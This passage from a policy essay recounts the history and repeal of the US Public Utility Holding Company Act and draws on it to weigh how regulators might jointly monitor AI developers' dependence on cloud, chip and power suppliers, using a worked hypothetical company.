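The industry announced a court challenge 17 days after the law passed, according to the SEC Historical Society. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up rule in 1946, in an opinion by Justice Murphy. Most companies had complied by the early 1950s, about 25 years after the FTC began its inquiry.

Economists disagree about whether the law helped. Pérez-González (2015), in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*, found that more than 40 per cent of the utilities in his sample became independent, and that these became more productive and profitable than those that stayed in groups. Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, found that the shares of both holding companies and their subsidiaries fell when the law looked more likely to pass, and concluded that outside shareholders had benefited from having a controlling owner.

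Both findings could be right. Share prices in 1935 reflected what investors expected, including years of litigation and forced sales, while Pérez-González measured what happened afterwards. Shareholders may also have lost profits that came from overcharging customers, in which case the public gained part of what they lost.

The law lasted 70 years, but the SEC applied it to fewer and fewer companies. *The Force Of The Public Utility Holding Company Act*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted slightly more than 100 utility holding systems the law might cover and found that the SEC was regulating only 14. *Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, a Cato Journal article, argued that the law protected entrenched managers from takeovers and stopped utilities from spreading their risks across regions and industries.

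The SEC's staff also came to favour repeal, and the SEC's report *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) recommended it, provided that states gained access to holding companies' books and federal officials could audit them. But Public Utilities Fortnightly's *SEC Calls for PUHCA Repeal* (1995) noted that some state commissions had neither the authority nor the staff to examine the records of a utility's affiliates.

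Congress repealed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 2005, more than 25 years after the SEC first recommended it (Melnyk and Lamb, *PUHCA's Gone*, 2006). The replacement mainly gives federal and state energy regulators access to books and records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006). In the same act, Congress required holding companies to get FERC's approval before merging with or acquiring utilities valued at more than $10 million. A state commission must describe the records it wants "in reasonable detail" during a formal proceeding, so it can confirm a suspicion more easily than it can discover a problem nobody has noticed.

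### Where the comparison with AI fails

Households in the 1920s usually had one electricity supplier and could not switch. Many customers of AI developers can switch, so high prices alone would do less damage. States already regulated electricity prices, and they learned from the inquiry which costs to question. No regulator sets the price of AI models, so if a similar inquiry uncovered overcharging, no one would have an obvious way to correct it.

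Utility holding companies mostly exercised control through votes, whereas cloud providers influence AI developers through contracts, loans and non-voting shares. A 10 per cent voting test would miss Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, even though together they owned 28 per cent of the company. The "controlling influence" test might catch them, but officials would have to prove that influence case by case.

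Congress could divide utilities by region because power lines and customers stay where they are. A model serves people everywhere from whichever data centre has room, so there is no natural boundary for splitting up a developer. Some of the most important suppliers, such as TSMC and ASML, are outside the United States, where the FTC would find it harder to compel answers.

The FTC had also documented widespread abuses before Congress acted. The evidence about AI companies so far shows dependence more clearly than abuse. That justifies collecting information but makes a much weaker case for breaking companies up.

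### A fictional developer with a blocked exit

Larkmoor is a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $2 billion. It rents computing power equal to 140,000 H100s from three cloud providers: 45 per cent from Ash, 35 per cent from Birch and 20 per cent from Cedar. Ash can end the contract on three months' notice, while Larkmoor must pay Ash at least $600 million a year until 2030. Larkmoor's founder owns 10 per cent of the company in ten-vote shares, which gives him 52.6 per cent of the votes. He also owns 15 per cent of Ash.

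Near one city, three project companies, Heron, Finch and Wren, have asked for 120, 90 and 90 megawatts from a substation with 210 megawatts to spare. Suppose the monitor looks closely at any developer that gets more than 40 per cent of its computing power from one supplier, owes one supplier more than a quarter of its revenue, or has a single holder with most of the votes. It also looks closely at any place where requested load exceeds spare capacity.

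| Measure | Figure | Who holds the record | What that body would probably conclude alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share | 45 per cent | Competition authority | High, but Birch could replace Ash within a year |
| Minimum payments to it | 30 per cent of revenue | Securities regulator | Affordable while revenue holds up |
| Founder's votes | 52.6 per cent | Securities regulator | Lawful and disclosed |
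| Requested local load | 300 of 210 megawatts | Utility | One of three customers will have to wait |

Larkmoor crosses every threshold, but these conclusions become alarming only when combined with the company codes on the power requests. The codes show that Heron and Finch belong to Ash, which applied first and will take all 210 spare megawatts. Wren belongs to Birch, which must wait three years for new equipment.

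Ash supplies Larkmoor with 63,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 88 megawatts including the building. Wren's request for 90 megawatts is close to that, and Birch confirms that it would use Wren if Larkmoor had to leave Ash. Replacing Ash would therefore take 36 months rather than 12. If all the replacement capacity arrives at the end of that period, Larkmoor would lose computing power equal to 14.85 months of its total supply (0.45 × (36 − 3)), up from 4.05 months (0.45 × (12 − 3)).

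Now suppose Ash asks for an extra $100 million a year for the same service. The founder bears $10 million of that through his shares in Larkmoor. Ash has no extra costs, so his 15 per cent stake in it gains $15 million before tax. His net gain is $5 million, and he has enough votes to keep directors who accept the increase.

Investors could learn about both of his holdings from the filings. But they would probably expect Larkmoor to threaten to move to Birch, and only the utility's records show that it could not carry out this threat for three years. The arrangement resembles Electric Bond & Share's fees, which also let a controlling owner gain from overcharging a company in which others owned most of the equity. Larkmoor's shareholders could still sue, though a lawsuit might take as long as getting the new equipment.

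A single combined score would hide most of this. If the monitor scored each measure out of 100, with 100 for a substation with no spare capacity, Larkmoor would average (45 + 30 + 52.6 + 100) / 4 = 57. A developer with scores of 90, 68, 10 and 60 on the same measures would also average 57. This second company would depend far more on its main supplier than Larkmoor does, but its shareholders could replace the board and its fallback site could get power, so the two companies would need different remedies from different institutions.

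The average could also improve while the danger stayed the same. If Larkmoor's founder gave up all his votes, the score would fall to 44, but Birch would still have to wait three years.

Keeping the four measures separate lets the monitor send each finding to somebody who can use it. The securities regulator could question Larkmoor's description of Birch as a fallback, and the competition authority could examine whether Ash needs all 210 megawatts or reserved some to keep Birch out. The utility could check whether Birch would accept a smaller connection sooner, but nobody could take away the founder's votes.

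### How joint monitoring could go wrong

Companies will restructure their dealings to stay below any published threshold. If Ash routed a seventh of its sales to Larkmoor through a reseller, its apparent share would fall from 45 to under 39 per cent. Companies can also stay below a threshold unintentionally. FTC staff found that nine of the 616 unreported acquisitions they studied would have exceeded the size threshold if deferred or conditional payments had counted towards the price.

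The 1935 law dealt with avoidance by combining its 10 per cent test with a broader test of "controlling influence". A monitor could similarly add up purchases through resellers and investigate some companies below the threshold. The drawback of the broader test is that a company cannot always tell in advance whether officials will think it has influence. A new law should also avoid the 1935 law's exemption rule, which freed any company that applied in good faith from the law's duties until the SEC decided, however long that took.

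Out-of-date records could be worse than none if people trusted them, and records can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, for example, rose by $6.8 billion within about a week in the autumn of 2026. Anyone filing an annual report would therefore also need to report large changes within, say, 30 days, and every line in the record should carry its date.

A monitor can reduce the damage from leaked trade secrets by holding less data. For example, two utilities could use encryption to compare their lists of customer codes and learn only which customers appear on both. That would expose many duplicate requests. It would miss a customer that gave each utility a different project company's code, so officials would still have to verify who was behind those companies.

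Political misuse is harder to prevent because the president can now fire FTC commissioners at will. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that President Trump could dismiss FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. A president could now replace commissioners who refused to investigate a company he disliked.

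The courts offer some protection against retaliatory demands for records. In August 2025 a federal judge provisionally blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, ruling that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Rules could also require the monitor to send identical questions to every company above a published size, publish the questions and log every official who opens a file. This would make selective treatment easier to detect, but it could not stop officials from acting selectively on accurate findings.

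Even an honest and current record may achieve little if nobody has the power to act on it. In 2005, energy regulators gained the right to inspect holding companies' books, but that right does not by itself let them order a company to change its structure. An AI monitor with only a right to information could still publish its findings, and customers could then protect themselves by arranging a second supplier.

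### Who should run it

Congress could create a new agency with authority over every part of the record, including bank loans and electricity requests. Congress could write confidentiality rules to suit the work and protect staff from interference as far as the Supreme Court allows. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes how the court treated the Federal Reserve differently from the FTC, but an AI monitor could not count on the same exception. A new agency would also take years to set up, and it would hold the most complete collection of secrets that anyone could steal or abuse.

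A lead agency with sharing agreements could start much sooner. The FTC could order nine companies to file annual reports under its existing powers, then check the answers against securities filings and energy records. Agreements with other agencies could not override the laws that protect merger filings, but they could cover company codes, public documents and specific questions. The arrangement would depend on each agency's leaders staying interested, and those leaders may change with every election.

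The system would cost little compared with what the industry spends. If the lead agency needs 40 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, and 50 companies eventually spend $500,000 each on their answers, the annual cost would be $10 million + $25 million = $35 million. That is about 0.005 per cent of the $750 billion that American companies are spending on data centres in 2026. The staffing and compliance figures are assumptions, and the total leaves out the harm from a leak or a politically motivated inquiry, which could cost far more.

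Independent trackers such as Cape Fear Advisors and Epoch AI already do some of this monitoring, and no president can dismiss their staff. But they cannot compel answers, and Epoch AI warns that it relies on the public part of analysts' research, so its work cannot replace the private versions. Trackers also need funders, who may have interests in the industry.

A lead agency and independent trackers would work better together than either would alone. The agency could publish totals that help trackers correct their estimates, and trackers could point out companies or ties that the agency had overlooked or chosen to ignore. The FTC could test the idea by issuing nine orders a year for two or three years before Congress considered a permanent agency. The FTC could end the test if the combined answers revealed nothing important that the separate overseers had missed.
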